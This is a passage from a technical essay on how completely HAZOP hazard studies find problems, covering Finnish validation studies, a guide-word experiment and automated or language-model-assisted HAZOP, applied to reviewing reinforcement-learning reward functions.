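### How much do industrial studies find?

Researchers have been checking industrial hazard studies since at least the early 1980s, but no comparable record exists for rewards. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, followed a risk analysis through the construction and operation of a chemical plant. He argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated, but a HAZOP worksheet normally records only the types they have found.

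The clearest figures come from a Finnish study, Suokas and Pyy's *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (1988). They collected 51 incident descriptions from seven process plants and added 18 from a data bank. For each factor that contributed to an incident, they judged whether a plant-wide analysis using each of the four methods, including HAZOP, would have identified it.

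| Type of contributing factor | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66% |
| Human | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All | 55% |

The methods did worst on maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process. These figures cover all four methods, so HAZOP alone could be better or worse. They also come from judgements made after the incidents, when it is easy to believe that a team would have foreseen what happened, so the true shares may be lower.

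A reward function consists of information and design decisions, which puts it closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. The 33% does not apply directly, because a reward formula is much smaller than a plant's management system, but the results for pipes and pumps are probably too optimistic for reward functions.

In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas compared independent analyses of the same object by HAZOP and by another method. He traced many of the omissions to the way analysts search, which is closer to following rules of thumb than an algorithm. The table of guide words can make the search look exhaustive, but a team can fill every cell without thinking of the consequence that matters. Paul Baybutt's 2015 critique of HAZOP covers the same danger, which Primatech summarises as a "deceptive sense of security" created by the method's apparent structure.

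Some guide words also take more work than others. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies and remarked that certain words have a "catch-all quality" that makes them hard to cover fully. "Other than" is an obvious candidate. Applied to a reward input, it covers every quantity except the right one, so a single example is far from enough. It makes sense to ask for several examples under "other than" and "as well as", whereas "reverse" usually needs only one.

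Rushton and colleagues also see a benefit in the method's repetition, because several prompts can lead to the same scenario, which gives the team a second chance to notice it. But the repetition is tedious and may make people less willing to suggest anything.

### Why good studies miss things

Specialists disagree about whether the method or its users are to blame. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and argues that only a system approach can provide completeness. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that the assumptions about accident causes behind HAZOP and other older tools are no longer complete.

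The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, disagrees. In its experience, the reports of well-run studies include the accidents that later occur, and most omissions arise because the client did not agree to a study of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It says 70–80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation. The consultancy has an interest in defending the method, and its claim about well-run studies is hard to test because a study that missed an accident can always be called badly run.

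Its explanation is still useful for rewards, which also have unusual modes of operation. A run may restart from a saved copy after a crash, switch to new weights halfway through, or move from simulation to a real robot. A collision counter that resets when training resumes, for instance, may cause no trouble in an uninterrupted run, so a team that applies the guide words only to ordinary training steps will miss it.

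The limits of HAZOP listed in the IEC standard support both sides. Some concern the method, such as its part-by-part approach. Another is that success depends heavily on the leader's ability and the team's knowledge. The standard also describes a failure that lies somewhere between the two. A deviation in one part may have its cause in another. Teams can avoid missing such causes by carrying their findings from part to part, but they frequently fail to do so.

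In the 2016 edition, the IEC describes HAZOP as a way to enhance sound design based on experience, not replace it. For rewards, this suggests starting, where possible, from a formula that has already worked on a similar task and using the guide words to examine any changes to it.

### A controlled experiment

Unlike the Finnish studies, *HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases* (Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2015) compared reviewers who used guide words with reviewers who worked without them. A use case describes step by step how somebody uses a program, for example to place an order. The reviewers listed events that could interrupt these steps, such as a rejected payment. Some used a HAZOP-based method, while others read the text and wrote down whatever occurred to them.

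The researchers ran the experiment with 18 students and again with 82 professionals. In both groups, the reviewers who used the HAZOP-based method found more events but worked more slowly. On average, reviewers found only 15% to 26% of the events in a reference list.

This is the best evidence that guide words help people find things they would otherwise overlook, and that people using them still miss a great deal. The task is closer to reviewing a reward than reviewing a chemical plant is, because the reviewers worked from a written description of what a program should do. But it did not require them to work out consequences, which is the harder part of reviewing a reward.

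A HAZOP team should do better than a single reviewer. If five people each had an independent 25% chance of finding any given event, together they would find

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$$

In practice they would find less, because people tend to notice and miss the same events, and because they influence one another when they discuss each prompt together. To benefit from the size of the team, members could write down their own deviations before the meeting, as the computer-vision team did with its checklist.

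### Leaving some of the work to software

Engineers have been trying to automate HAZOP for decades, with mixed results. Pasman and Rogers review about 20 years of attempts in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*. The developers of one program, HAZID, judged only about 10–30% of its scenarios to be correct and useful. Another program, PHASuite, cut the time for a study by about half. In *Automated HAZOP revisited*, Taylor (2017) draws on more than 30 years of using such tools and reports that they significantly improve the quality of a study when people use them alongside manual methods. He describes the gain in efficiency as "limited but valuable".

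Those programs followed rules about pipes and equipment. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tried a large language model instead, using a portable water production system as their example. They split the task into several prompts, gave the model worked examples, and had experts on the system assess the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of its output. They aimed to support the early stages of hazard identification, not to replace the team, and they advise caution about some uses.

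Whether a draft saves labour depends on how much of it people have to reject. Suppose a model writes a row for each of the 280 prompts in a ten-term reward, and the useful share is the same as HAZID's. The team would keep between 28 and 84 rows, and just reading all 280 would take 14 hours at three minutes per row. A language model in 2026 may well do much better than a rule-based program from around 2000, but somebody has to measure the useful share on real rewards before promising a saving.

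One advantage rewards have over pipes is that a program can calculate the returns for a list of behaviours, vary each weight until the best behaviour changes, and fill in those limits without any judgement. That would leave people more time for the prompts that need imagination. The language model could then suggest more behaviours for the program to score, and a wrong suggestion would waste only a little computing time.

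A team should not use the overlap between two drafts by the same language model to estimate how complete its list of hazards is, because the model will tend to omit the same hazards from both.
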